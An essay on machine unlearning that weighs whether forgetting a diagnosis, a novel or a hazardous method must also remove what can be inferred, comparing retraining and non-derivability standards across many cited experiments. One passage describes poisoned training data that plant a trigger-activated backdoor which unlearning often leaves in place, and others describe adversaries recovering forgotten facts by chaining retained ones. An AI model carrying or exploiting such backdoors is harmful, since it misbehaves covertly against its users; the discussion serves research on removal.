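# Whether forgetting for privacy, copyright and safety should require removing what can be inferred

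## What a model is asked to forget, and what can still be inferred

Machine unlearning is research on making a trained model forget. It grew out of European privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data, and researchers wanted to know what that right could mean once a model had been trained on the data. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) lists private data, copyrighted material, toxic content, stale facts and dangerous capabilities as things people now want to edit out of models.

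A forget request is a demand that a trained model no longer hold or reveal some data, fact, work or ability. A patient may want her medical details removed, a publisher may want a novel removed, and a government or developer may want to remove hazardous knowledge, meaning technical knowledge that could materially help someone cause mass harm. Even when exactly the requested material is deleted, the model or its user can sometimes work it out from what remains. An inferable consequence is something that the remaining material does not state but that someone can work out from it.

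### Why a model is not a database

A hospital can erase a diagnosis from a database by finding the patient's row and deleting the entry, though copies may remain in backups. A language model doesn't store each piece of information in its own location. During training, software feeds the model a passage of text, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, and shifts the model's parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output) slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. By the end of training, a single passage has left a faint trace across a great many parameters, mixed with the traces of everything else. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly find and delete one piece of information in a model's parameters.

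Engineers can search and edit training data like any other dataset. They pick out a forget set, which contains the exact training examples whose influence they want to remove. The rest is the retained data. Training a new model from scratch on only the retained data produces the retrained model, which the forget set cannot have influenced. Retraining a large model is so expensive that most methods instead adjust the existing model to approximate the retrained one.

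Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims of forgetting, removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's parameters. Suppression makes a model, or the system around it, less likely to output chosen content, whatever its parameters contain. For example, a developer can train the model to refuse questions about a topic or put a filter between the model and the user. Suppression doesn't guarantee removal. A filter generally has to contain information about what it blocks, so the system as a whole still has that information. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, point out that a paraphrased question, another language or a little further training often brings suppressed material back. Removal doesn't guarantee suppression either. An engineer can delete every example containing a particular phone number and retrain the model, but it may still produce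 that number because it has seen many others.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, ask which of two models a person should prefer. The first never trained on her data but may still reveal private information about her. The second did train on her data but is certified not to reveal such information. They prefer the second. A person who objects to a company using her records at all would presumably choose the first.

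Information deleted from a database can also be inferred from what remains. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) gives a small table of five employees with one person's salary band blanked out. The rest of the row still lists team, job title, level and manager. Everyone else at the same level is in band B4, so anyone who reads the table can fill in the blank. Databases had this problem before language models did, but a language model can also make the inference itself, so a user can ask for the missing value without having to notice the pattern.

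### A diagnosis, a novel and a method called H

Suppose a model's training data include hospital notes about a patient, Maria, who asks the developer to make the model forget that she has type 2 diabetes. The developer puts every document that states her diagnosis in the forget set and retrains the model without those documents. But the retained data still include a pharmacy letter mentioning that Maria takes metformin, and many medical pages explaining that metformin treats type 2 diabetes. The retrained model has never processed a sentence linking Maria to diabetes, but it may well answer correctly when asked what condition she has. That answer is inferred personal data, which means information about an identifiable person that was worked out from other information rather than collected from that person.

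Suppose a publisher asks a developer to make a model forget a novel. The developer deletes every copy of the text but keeps the reviews, study guides and plot summaries. From these the model can still name the characters and retell the story, including the ending. But no summary of a three-hundred-page book determines its wording, which is the core of what copyright covers. Protected expression is the original wording, imagery or other creative form of a work, as opposed to its ideas and facts.

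Some of the wording may survive anyway, because reviews quote it. Liu notes that a newspaper asking a developer to unlearn its articles cannot list all the quotations and reworkings of them. For *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, small by present standards, on web text. They collected 50-token passages (a token is a word or a piece of one) that a model could complete word for word when given the first half. Then they deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. When they deleted only exact matches, the new models could still complete as many as 40 percent of the passages. When they used the strictest filter, which also removed any stretch of text sharing five consecutive tokens with a target passage, the figure fell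 to about 1 percent.

Liu and colleagues found near-copies in the data for every surviving passage they looked up, and the text that got past the strictest filter was increasingly predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model creatively recomposing lost text. A quotation that survives in a review is really a gap in the forget set rather than an inference, and a more thorough search would close it. But the plot would remain in the data unless the reviews were removed too.

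The last request concerns a dangerous method, H. The developer deletes every document that describes H but keeps general science, including facts A, B and C. Each of these facts appears in ordinary textbooks and has legitimate uses, but someone who sees how to combine them can infer H. Bogen and colleagues give a mild version of the problem, in which the contents of a high school chemistry course are enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Hardly anyone would want a model stripped of high school chemistry. Maria's diagnosis can be inferred from the retained data in one short step, but inferring H may take many steps, so whether it can be recovered depends largely on how well the model or its user can reason.

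### Three routes back to a forgotten item

A route is a set of retained facts, general patterns or user-supplied facts from which someone can work out a forgotten item.

A model follows a deductive route when it infers something from facts stated outright in the retained data. For example, it could infer Maria's illness from her prescription and the purpose of metformin. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) trained models on invented facts and then tested whether they could answer questions that required combining two facts, without writing out their reasoning. The models failed when both facts were newly taught, but could succeed when one was new and the other was common knowledge. Maria's case is of the second kind, because it combines an obscure fact about a person with a familiar fact about a drug.

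Newer models are better at combining facts they have already learned. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died, and required an immediate answer with no written reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-step questions and 34 percent of the three-step questions correctly, compared with 9.7 and 3.9 percent for GPT-4, a much older model. These figures understate what a user can get from a model that is allowed to work through the steps in writing. They also mean that an item one model cannot infer from the retained data can be easy for its successor to infer from the same data.

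A model can also infer Maria's condition statistically, without any retained fact about her treatment. Suppose the pharmacy letter is removed too, and the retained data include only her age, where she lives and the symptoms she has mentioned, along with thousands of other people's records. The model has learned from those records which conditions tend to go with which ages and symptoms, and it can apply the pattern to her. A search of the training data won't find this pattern because no single document states it.

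Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested how well models can combine scattered evidence of this kind. They trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between a place labelled "City 50337" and various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away from it. None of the statements named the place. Afterwards the model could identify it as Paris and say which country it is in and what people eat there. In another test, each training example gave the result of a single coin flip, and the model could then report the coin's bias. The ability was patchy. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the mathematical functions in a third test, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks where the two were compared. Even so, the experiment was designed as a stand-in for deleting a dangerous fact while leaving hints of it in other documents, so its results are a reason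 for concern about H.

A prompt-supplied route depends on something the user types. Bogen and colleagues describe a person whose records the developer has fully removed. A user enters what is publicly known about her, such as her address and demographic details, and the model combines this with patterns learned from similar people to produce a statement about her health. Similarly, a user can paste in a chapter of the novel and ask for the next one, or can already know A and B of the method and ask for an innocent explanation of C. Retraining alone cannot block this route, because the missing piece was never in the training data. Only suppression, or removing whatever the model combines with the prompt, can help.

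### Deductions and guesses

Some of these inferences are strict deductions, in which the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and others are only likely. If Maria had been taking nusinersen, which is approved only for spinal muscular atrophy, her prescription and the rule "only people with that disease receive this drug" would together establish her diagnosis. Doctors prescribe metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome as well as diabetes, so inferring diabetes from it is only a good guess. Even an inference that looks certain can be wrong. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model that has learned that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday and that Susan lives in Philadelphia. The model concludes that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, but he might be joining by video call.

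Inferring an illness from a drug is an example of abduction, which means inferring the most likely explanation. Models can also do some abduction. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, after learning facts about fictitious chatbots, could infer which one had produced a given text, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of this ability.

The salary table contains both kinds of inference. In that table, an employee's level fixes the missing band exactly, while team and job title only narrow it to B4 or B5. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that existing deletion systems cannot represent this difference. Such systems must either treat every link as certain and delete far too much, or ignore weak links, even though many weak links together can reveal a lot. The researchers propose instead to measure how much the remaining data shift an observer's belief. For example, a stranger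 might put the chance that Maria has diabetes at one in ten. If the pharmacy letter raises it to nine in ten, the letter has disclosed nearly everything, while her age and postcode disclose very little if they raise it only to one in eight.

### How far a request reaches

None of this settles what the developer owes Maria, the publisher or the public. A forget request seldom specifies exactly what it covers. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France must also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. Liu wonders whether forgetting Joe Biden includes forgetting the colour of his cat. More generally, when a model forgets something, must it also lose any of the inferences that lead back to it, and is the answer the same for a diagnosis, a novel and H?

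There are three competing standards for when forgetting succeeds. The retraining standard, which Yoon and colleagues defend, counts forgetting as successful when the model is close to indistinguishable from the retrained model, whatever the retrained model can still infer. The non-derivability standard requires that nobody can derive the forgotten item from what the model still knows. Wu and colleagues (2024) formulated it for facts in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, and *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) takes it up again. The purpose-based standard uses the reason for a request to decide which inferable consequences must also be removed. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) move in that direction in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, where they treat deleting a user's data and removing a dangerous ability as separate problems.

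## The view that a model retrained without the data sets one standard for all

Yoon and colleagues want researchers to use the term "machine unlearning" only for removing a precisely specified forget set, with success measured against a model retrained without that set. They would use the terms suppression, editing or alignment for other methods that now go by the name, such as training a model to refuse, overwriting a fact or filtering outputs. Their argument is about terminology, but it implies a general rule that a model may keep every inference the retrained model could also make.

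Supporters' best argument is that a request phrased by topic doesn't specify exactly what to remove. "Forget Stephen King" could mean his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film adaptations. A request to forget bomb-making could cover only step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of chemistry as well. Someone has to choose, and two developers who choose differently can both report success. If the request is a list of training files, no one has to make that choice. What the model would have been like without those files is a question of fact, though an expensive one to answer. The standard also fits a common complaint behind forget requests, that a company used material it had no right to use. The natural remedy is to make the model what it would have been without that material.

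### What "indistinguishable" means

Training is partly random. The software typically starts from random parameters and shuffles the examples, so two runs on the same data give two different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities and not individual models. Let D be the full training data, F the forget set and R the retained data, that is, D without F. Write Θ_D for the model that comes out of training on D, and Θ_R for the model that comes out of training on R. An unlearning method takes Θ_D and F and returns an updated model, Θ′. The method achieves exact unlearning if

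𝓛(Θ′) = 𝓛(Θ_R)

where 𝓛 stands for the probability distribution over possible models. If one laboratory could train and unlearn a million times while another retrained a million times, each possible model would turn up about equally often in both.

Hardly any method for large models can meet this, so researchers allow some slack. A widely used version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting how much one person's data can change the result of an analysis. It requires, for every set S of possible models, that

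Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] + δ

Pr[Θ_R ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] + δ

Here Pr[Θ′ ∈ S] is the probability that the unlearned model belongs to S. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small extra allowance. When both are zero, the two lines amount to exact unlearning. The same limits hold for anything a user then does with the model, including asking it a question. Yoon and colleagues also accept other measures, as long as they measure the distance to the retrained model.

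Suppose the retrained model answers some question correctly 30 percent of the time, ε is 0.1 and δ is too small to matter. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the first line caps the unlearned model's rate of correct answers at 30 × 1.105, or about 33 percent. The second line sets a floor of 30 ÷ 1.105, or about 27 percent. A method that reduces the rate to zero fails, because the second line would hold only if δ were at least 0.3.

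The inequalities also apply to wrong answers, which narrows the range allowed for the unlearned model when the retrained model is nearly always right. If the retrained model names Maria's diabetes 90 percent of the time, because it has the pharmacy letter and the pages about metformin, the unlearned model has to name it between about 89 and 91 percent of the time. A method that made the model name it less often than this would protect her better but would not count as unlearning.

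### What the model keeps and what it loses

The model may therefore keep any conclusion that the retained data support, but no others. This resolves the puzzle about Paris and the Eiffel Tower without a theory of which facts follow from which. The developer lists the documents to delete, and the model may still place the tower in the capital of France if a model trained on the remaining documents would do so. By the same rule, the model may still infer H as long as the textbooks contain A, B and C, and it may still learn the novel's plot from reviews.

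In *DUSK*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested both halves of the rule. If a newspaper report describes an earthquake that Wikipedia also covers, for example, deleting the report should remove its wording but leave the earthquake's size and date. The researchers invented 120 professors and described them in five documents, each in a different style. Sixty professors appeared in all five documents, and each document also described twelve who appeared in no other. The researchers further trained (fine-tuned) an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on all five documents, and a second copy on all but the first. Because the professors were fictitious, the original Llama model had no information about them, so the second model didn't have to be trained from scratch. On facts found only in the omitted document, the second model scored 5.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the right answers, compared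 with 83.8 for the first model. On the shared facts, the second model scored 98.3 and the first 98.6.

Jeung and colleagues also tried nine methods that take less computation than retraining, and none came near either figure. These methods left scores between 24.3 and 55.1 on the facts that should have been removed, and lowered scores on the shared facts to between 33.5 and 74.0. Each method was stopped once it had done a set amount of damage to facts unique to the other documents, so longer runs might have deleted more and damaged more. The experiment also covers only facts that another document states outright. No model had to combine two facts to recover a third, so only the definition supports the rule for a route like Maria's.

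The rule can also require a developer to remove capabilities it would like to keep. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained, without authorisation, on worked mathematical solutions generated by a competitor's model. The model gets better at mathematics in general, even on problems unlike those in the set, but the developer later has to unlearn the solutions. Yoon and colleagues call the improvement a derived capability, a skill that comes from the forget set but extends beyond its examples. Under the rule, the model must lose only the mathematical ability that a model retrained without the solutions would lack. A developer who finds a way to delete the solutions and keep the derived skill may have built something useful, but has not unlearned the solutions by this standard.

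Poisoned data are a second case. An attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave when a certain trigger appears in the prompt. Whether the trigger still works after unlearning matters far more than whether the model can recite those examples. Yoon and colleagues cite tests in which existing unlearning methods often left the bad behaviour in place. I think these cases count in the standard's favour, because they show that it does not simply let developers keep whatever they find convenient.

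### Why a refusal proves little

A developer who wants to show that a model has forgotten something usually asks it questions on the subject and reports how badly it does. By the retraining standard, a low score is poor evidence, because a model retrained without the data would usually still answer some of the questions correctly.

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, made a retrained model part of the test. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned models on this material. The task is then to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Llama-2-7B could have known nothing about these people before fine-tuning, but its answers still scored 0.364 for word overlap with the correct ones, compared with 0.985 afterwards. An answer that gives the wrong genre can still repeat the author's name and half the sentence. A model that scores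 zero is therefore doing more than lacking the knowledge, such as refusing to answer or producing nonsense.

Maini and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the retrained one using questions about the forgotten authors. For each question, they average the probabilities that a model gives to several false answers and divide by the probability it gives to a paraphrase of the true one, adjusting for length. A model that knows the answer gets a low ratio. They then compare the two models' ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and gives a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the distributions were the same. When forgetting two authors, none of their four methods got a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the models were still distinguishable. With larger forget sets, some methods scored well, but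 the models had become unusable. For two authors, even a high p-value would be weak evidence that the models match, because a test on 40 questions can easily miss a real difference.

According to Yoon and colleagues, several later papers reused the TOFU questions, left out the retrained model and counted any failure to reproduce the answer as success. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" scores very well on that measure. Among other standard tests, MUSE uses a retrained model for some of its scores, while WMDP, which covers weapons-related knowledge, doesn't use one.

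Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, compared unlearned models with models retrained without the data. One question was what an invented author's father did for a living. Models that had never seen the author's profile guessed jobs such as videographer, dermatologist in Taipei and massage therapist. Models treated with common unlearning methods repeated the word "narratives", produced garbled sentences about hairdressing, or replied that the subject was outside their understanding. For each pair of models, the researchers then sampled 100 answers per question from each model and measured how improbable those answers were under the other. No method brought an unlearned model as close to a retrained one as two retrained models were to each other. Two methods moved the model further away as unlearning continued.

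A refusal can also reveal information. Cho and colleagues found that image models made to forget Van Gogh's style produced pictures with no particular style when asked for a Van Gogh, whereas retrained models drew in a consistent but wrong style. Anyone who noticed the lack of style could work out what the developer had deleted. Likewise, if a model discusses everyone's health but Maria's, a user may suspect that there is something to find.

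They also found a fault in TOFU's own score. On a logarithmic scale where zero is best, one method improved a model from −20.7 to −5.0, which is still a clear failure but looks like progress. Yet the model could recite, word for word, that a supposedly forgotten author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The score relies on paraphrased answers, and the model still gave the original wording a high probability. Recalculated with the original wording, the score was −31. Comparison with a retrained model is of limited use if it covers too few of the things a model might write.

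Retraining also poses a practical difficulty, because training the same model twice on the same data can produce significantly different outputs, as Cooper, Bogen and colleagues point out. In the example of the author's father, Cho and colleagues' figures imply that one retrained model answered "a professional videographer" about 30 percent of the time, and two others about 6 and 0.2 percent. The researchers stress that all three favoured much the same group of answers, but a permitted range of 27 to 33 percent would exclude two of them. The (ε, δ) definition concerns probabilities across many training runs, so an auditor with a single retrained model cannot check it.

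### Whether the retrained model is the right one to match

The obvious objection to this standard is cost, since nobody is going to retrain a leading model to check one deletion. Yoon and colleagues reply that a definition can be right even if nobody can afford to apply it in full. A developer can use a stand-in, such as a copy of the model saved before the disputed data was added or a smaller retraining experiment, and say what the stand-in leaves out. Without one, the developer can claim only that the model doesn't reveal the material.

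That would be enough for many people, and Yoon and colleagues agree if exposure is the only concern. But a model that doesn't reveal the material on a fixed list of questions may still reveal it later, because just storing its parameters at lower precision can bring back material that seemed to be gone. Suppressing those answers also doesn't remove skills such as the improved mathematics.

Some critics would count safety-driven removal as unlearning, and others would keep the word for everything and add qualifiers, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues accept qualifiers if each comes with a stated guarantee and a matching test. They resist the looser usage because it hides the decision about how far to follow the links between facts. They argue that someone must make this decision even with a formal map of which facts follow from which.

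The objection that matters most to Maria is that the retrained model may be the wrong thing to match. It may invent an answer where the old model gave a correct one, and it may still give the right answer because the same information appears elsewhere. Yoon and colleagues accept both points. They say that unlearning does not guarantee that a model will be accurate or silent, and that if the retained data contain the information, the model should be able to answer from data the developer is authorised to use. They treat any further demand as a matter of policy about outputs, and decline to say which aim is preferable.

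The reply is consistent, but it defends the retraining standard only as the meaning of a term. It does not show that Maria, the publisher or the public should be satisfied when a model meets that standard. Applying one rule to all three requests requires a further premise, that the only thing wrong in each case is the use of particular files. This is plausible for the unauthorised mathematical solutions but hard to believe for H, because nobody minds which document the model learned H from. The reply also assumes that the developer is authorised to use whatever data remains, and Maria may never have agreed to the use of the pharmacy letter either.

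### Who draws up the forget set

This standard assumes that the list of files to remove is already settled. Cooper, Bogen and colleagues object that drawing up the list involves "difficult, if not arbitrary, trade-offs". Suppose a woman asks the developer of an image generator to remove pictures of her. The list could include only portraits, or also family photographs, or even street scenes where she appears in the background. If the request concerns Spiderman, someone has to decide whether to include snapshots of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes. A longer list leaves less of the material in place but also deletes things that nobody complained about.

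The retraining experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest how much depends on the choice of filter. Models trained from scratch after exact-match filtering could still complete many of the deleted passages, but those trained after the strictest filtering could complete hardly any. Each model met the retraining standard perfectly for its own forget set, because it was trained only on the filtered data. The exact filter kept 99.95 percent of the training text, and the strictest kept about 69 percent. They were filtering for at least 76,000 passages at once, so filtering for a single novel would remove far less, but catching every near-copy still means losing more training text.

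People can deliberately evade any rule based on shared wording. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, which the models almost certainly hadn't seen, and made up to 2,000 altered copies of each. They replaced tokens at random, or switched letters between upper and lower case, so that no copy shared a long enough run of tokens with the original for a search for matching runs to put it in the forget set. After fine-tuning on the altered copies, many models could write out the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters could do this when about half the tokens in each copy were random.

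Forget requests that are too broad also do damage. *Confess What You Know* (2026) examines requests that include text the model never saw. The retraining standard calls for no change in response to such text, because it was never in the training data. But gradient ascent, a common method that in effect runs training backwards on the forget set, changed the model anyway, and the unseen text accounted for most of the harm to what the model should have kept. Requests that were too narrow left memorised text in the model.

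Yoon and colleagues grant that a precise forget set can be hard to specify, but say that this is not the core issue. Maini and colleagues, by contrast, call finding the forget set one of the two major challenges in practice, and acknowledge that TOFU supplies it.

The objection matters little when a request concerns a source. A developer who has kept good records can list a competitor's solutions, or everything from one website, by where the files came from, without judging what they mean. But Maria's request concerns a fact, and a request about H concerns a method, so the outcome depends on which texts the developer chooses to list. The retrained model meets the standard whether or not the forget set includes the pharmacy letter, but it can deduce Maria's diagnosis only if the letter stays in the training data. A developer could even block H by listing every text that states A, B or C. The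 retraining standard is compatible with all of these lists, so it cannot determine which one to use.

The retraining standard is still useful. Any rule requires someone to specify what the model should forget, and outsiders can at least inspect and dispute a list of files. Once the list exists, comparing the model with one retrained without those files can expose a developer who has only trained the model to withhold the information. But for a fact about a person, the natural way to draw up the list is to include the documents that would let someone infer the fact, and the retraining standard provides no way to identify them.

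## The view that a forgotten fact must not be derivable from what remains

The non-derivability standard gives a developer a reason to include the pharmacy letter in Maria's forget set. It starts with the fact to be forgotten and works back to whatever would let someone infer it. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu and colleagues argue for this standard by describing an attack on a model that has unlearned a fact and no longer outputs it. An adversary asks the model for two other facts and combines them to recover the missing one. Wu and colleagues call this kind of forgetting superficial, but it could count as a success under the retraining standard, because a model retrained without the target documents might reveal the same two facts.

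### Superficial, deep and minimal unlearning

Wu and colleagues treat a model's knowledge as a set of facts, each linking two things by a relation. For example, (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross) means that Camila's child is Wyatt. Call this set K, and let L be a set of logical rules for inferring facts from other facts. The deductive closure, Ω(K, L), is everything in K plus everything that repeated use of the rules can add. Suppose a method removes a set of facts U in order to forget a target fact t. It has deeply unlearned t if

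t ∉ Ω(K − U, L)

or in words, if the rules cannot rebuild t from the facts that are left. Unlearning is superficial if the method removes t but the rules can still rebuild it. A minimal deep unlearning set is one that satisfies the condition above, but would no longer do so if the developer put any of its members back.

In the paper's example, the target is the fact that Camila's child is Wyatt. The model has also learned that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier. One of the rules is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then X's child is Y. If the developer deletes only the target, it can still be derived from the other two facts, so the unlearning is superficial. Deleting the fatherhood as well prevents this, because no rule leads from a marriage alone to a child. Deleting the marriage instead of the fatherhood works just as well. Both options are minimal,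 while deleting all three facts also works but removes one more than necessary.

If we add the statement that Xavier's wife is Camila, a developer who wants to remove the marriage has to delete two statements, because both describe the same marriage. There are still two minimal sets, but one now contains two facts and the other three. A set is minimal if no fact in it can be restored without making the forgotten fact derivable again, so a minimal set is not necessarily the smallest possible.

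Either set satisfies the definition. One leaves the model without the fact of who Wyatt's father is, and the other without the fact of whom Camila married. Camila, Wyatt and Xavier might well disagree about which is better, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by logic.

The definition also depends on its rules being correct. Camila could be Wyatt's stepmother, which would make the deduction false. The paper prints ten rules for inferring that someone is a person's child, and two of them would also count a son-in-law or daughter-in-law. The definition leaves out inferences that are only probable, which are the kind Maria is most likely to face. Her metformin prescription makes diabetes likely but not certain, so no valid rule derives the diagnosis from the prescription. By this definition, the developer has deeply unlearned her diagnosis as soon as the model loses the sentences that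 state it, even if the pharmacy letter lets a stranger guess it nine times out of ten. If she were taking nusinersen, which would make the deduction certain, the definition would require the developer to delete either the letter or the medical fact linking the drug to the disease.

### The cost of deleting one fact

To test existing methods, Wu and colleagues invented a family network of 100 people across four generations. Their dataset, EDU-RELAT, has 400 family relationships, 48 rules, and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. They fine-tuned four models on it (GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama2-7b and Llama3-8b, which have 1.3 to 8 billion parameters) and then tried to make each model forget 55 of the family facts, one at a time.

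They compared gradient ascent with three other methods. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes the target less probable than it was in the original model while limiting how far the model drifts. The task vector method trains a copy of the model heavily on the target, then subtracts the resulting change in parameters from the original model. The Who's Harry Potter method also uses an overtrained copy, but lowers the probability of the words that the copy favours.

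They scored each method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal deep unlearning set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest figure. Accuracy is the share of all facts outside that set that the model still gets right. Finding the best-matching set exactly can be computationally intractable, so they generated a sample of minimal sets for each target. More than half the facts in the dataset had between 6 and 17 of these sets, and forgetting a single fact could mean removing more than ten facts.

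No method reached 80 percent on both scores. The best result came from gradient ascent on Llama2-7b, which kept 77 percent of the other facts once recall had reached 80 percent, losing roughly 160 facts out of 700 to forget one. The best figures on the two smallest models were 66 and 62 percent, and the Who's Harry Potter method never kept more than 21 percent. Gradient ascent could remove the target alone without much loss of accuracy, so the larger loss came from trying to remove its supporting facts too.

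Even these results overstate how well the target is protected, because any true recall below 100 percent leaves open at least one route to deriving it. A deletion that blocked every route would have to contain a whole minimal set. Suppose a method deletes the target and the statement that Camila's husband is Xavier, but leaves the statement that Xavier's wife is Camila. It has removed two of the three facts in the larger minimal set, so its recall is 67 percent, but anyone can still work out the target, that Wyatt is Camila's child.

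### Searching for routes and cutting them

A real model doesn't come with a list of its facts and rules, so in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues search the model for ways to derive the fact that is to be forgotten. They use facts from the Harry Potter novels. One is that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, which follows from Arthur Weasley being the father of both.

For each target, their program prompts the model about one of the two characters and collects the names in its answer, along with names that don't appear there but can be decoded from the model's internal layers. It then checks how each name is connected to the character, and repeats the process from there until it reaches the other character. Another language model checks whether the facts along each path support the target. The program then chooses a minimum cut, which is the set of facts with the lowest total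 weight that breaks every path it has found. A fact has more weight if the model is more confident of it.

The researchers tried this on 100 targets each for Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, and compared it with deleting only the targets and with deleting every supporting fact found. The table gives the results for gradient ascent. The score for routes is the average score of the supporting paths. A path scores 1 if the model now gets any fact on it wrong. Otherwise, its score depends on how far the model's confidence in the weakest fact has dropped. The score for nearby facts is the share of related facts for which the model's answer stayed the same.

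| Facts deleted | Qwen: routes broken | Qwen: nearby facts unchanged | Gemma: routes broken | Gemma: nearby facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.552 | 0.888 |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.963 | 0.707 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.690 | 0.905 |

After losing all the supporting facts, Gemma got a perfect score for breaking routes, but it also changed its answer to every nearby question and scored zero on a general reasoning test. A model that gets everything wrong will break every route, so the score can't be used to tell forgetting from general damage. Removing only the minimum cut restored the nearby facts but lost much of the protection. On Qwen, the minimum cut kept nearly all of the protection and did slightly less damage than removing all the supporting facts, though the model still lost more nearby facts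 than when only the targets were removed.

The search also misses paths. It found at least one valid path for 93 percent of the targets on Gemma and 96 percent on Qwen. But on Gemma it found only 1,376 valid paths, while a search of a reference graph built from the books found 2,794. Under the non-derivability standard, one missed path is enough to fail. Forgetting also got harder as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score for paths fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200, all from the same set of novels.

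### Asking in a different way

A test that uses only one kind of indirect question can make forgetting look more thorough than it is. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that follow six patterns of reasoning. Answering one might require chaining two facts, applying a general rule to a case, or carrying a property over from one name of a thing to another. It might also require finding what satisfies several conditions, ruling out all but one answer, or reasoning back from a negated consequence (if every French citizen is a European citizen, then someone who is not a European citizen is not a French citizen).

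Forget quality is the percentage of a model's earlier accuracy that unlearning removes. With the task vector method, Llama-3.1-8B scored 63.5 on chained questions but 27.6 on questions that reason back from a negated consequence, so it kept more than 70 percent of its accuracy on the latter. The hardest type of question to block depends on the method. Gradient ascent on the same model scored slightly higher on negated consequences (88.6) than on chained questions (82.8), but only 33.3 on questions that work by elimination. A method that shifts the model's attention away from key words scored −43.9 on negated consequences, which means the model became more accurate. Unlearning can't have taught it the fact, so these scores presumably also reflect changes in how the model handles each type of question.

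Most of these questions require the model to reason from the forgotten fact to a further conclusion, whereas the attack that Wu and colleagues describe derives the forgotten fact from others. For example, the forgotten fact might be that a man called Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the question asks on which continent he held citizenship. A correct answer suggests that the fact is still in the model in some form, but doesn't show that anyone could derive it from what remained if it were removed. The results are therefore better evidence against the unlearning methods than for the non-derivability standard.

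The method in *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) suppresses the target fact while training the model to keep ten closely related ones, so that the surrounding knowledge survives. On Llama-3-8B, the unlearned model failed every multi-step question about the forgotten facts and scored 0.698 for keeping unrelated ones, about the same as before. This is an excellent result by the usual measures, but if the kept facts include the two that imply the target, an adversary can still ask for each and combine them. A model that cannot answer an indirect question may therefore still fail the non-derivability standard.

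### Facts that nobody asked to delete

Critics of deep unlearning object that it destroys harmless facts. Wyatt's paternity, for example, isn't secret, and nobody asked the developer to remove it. The experiments understate this damage. Wu and colleagues leave the minimal set out of their accuracy score, so a model that forgets who Wyatt's father is can still get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues likewise exclude a target's supporting facts when they sample nearby ones. Both papers count only the additional damage to facts that the standard would have allowed the model to keep.

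Better methods might reduce that additional damage, but where it will fall is still hard to predict. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles and on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. When asked for people's private details, such as their email addresses, the model answered correctly 14.5 percent of the time. The researchers then used gradient ascent to make the model forget a fifth of the private records. Its accuracy fell to 0.49 percent on those records and to 0.43 percent on the private records they hadn't targeted. Scores on questions about the news articles hardly changed.

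The wider forgetting was welcome here because all the records were private. It would be less welcome to someone who relied on a model for the contact details of people who never asked to be forgotten. Chen and colleagues also examined which records the forgetting spread to. The best predictor was whether training on a record would push the model's parameters in a similar direction to training on the submitted ones (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match). A person's position in the network of who emailed whom predicted almost nothing (−0.05). They conclude that private details, unlike general knowledge, don't depend on one another logically. The email network is a poor test of this, because nobody can deduce a stranger's address from who emails whom. Wu and colleagues did find a pattern that people can recognise. When gradient ascent deleted a family relationship from the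 larger models, about 60 percent of the other family facts survived, compared with more than 80 percent of the facts about jobs, birthplaces and birth years.

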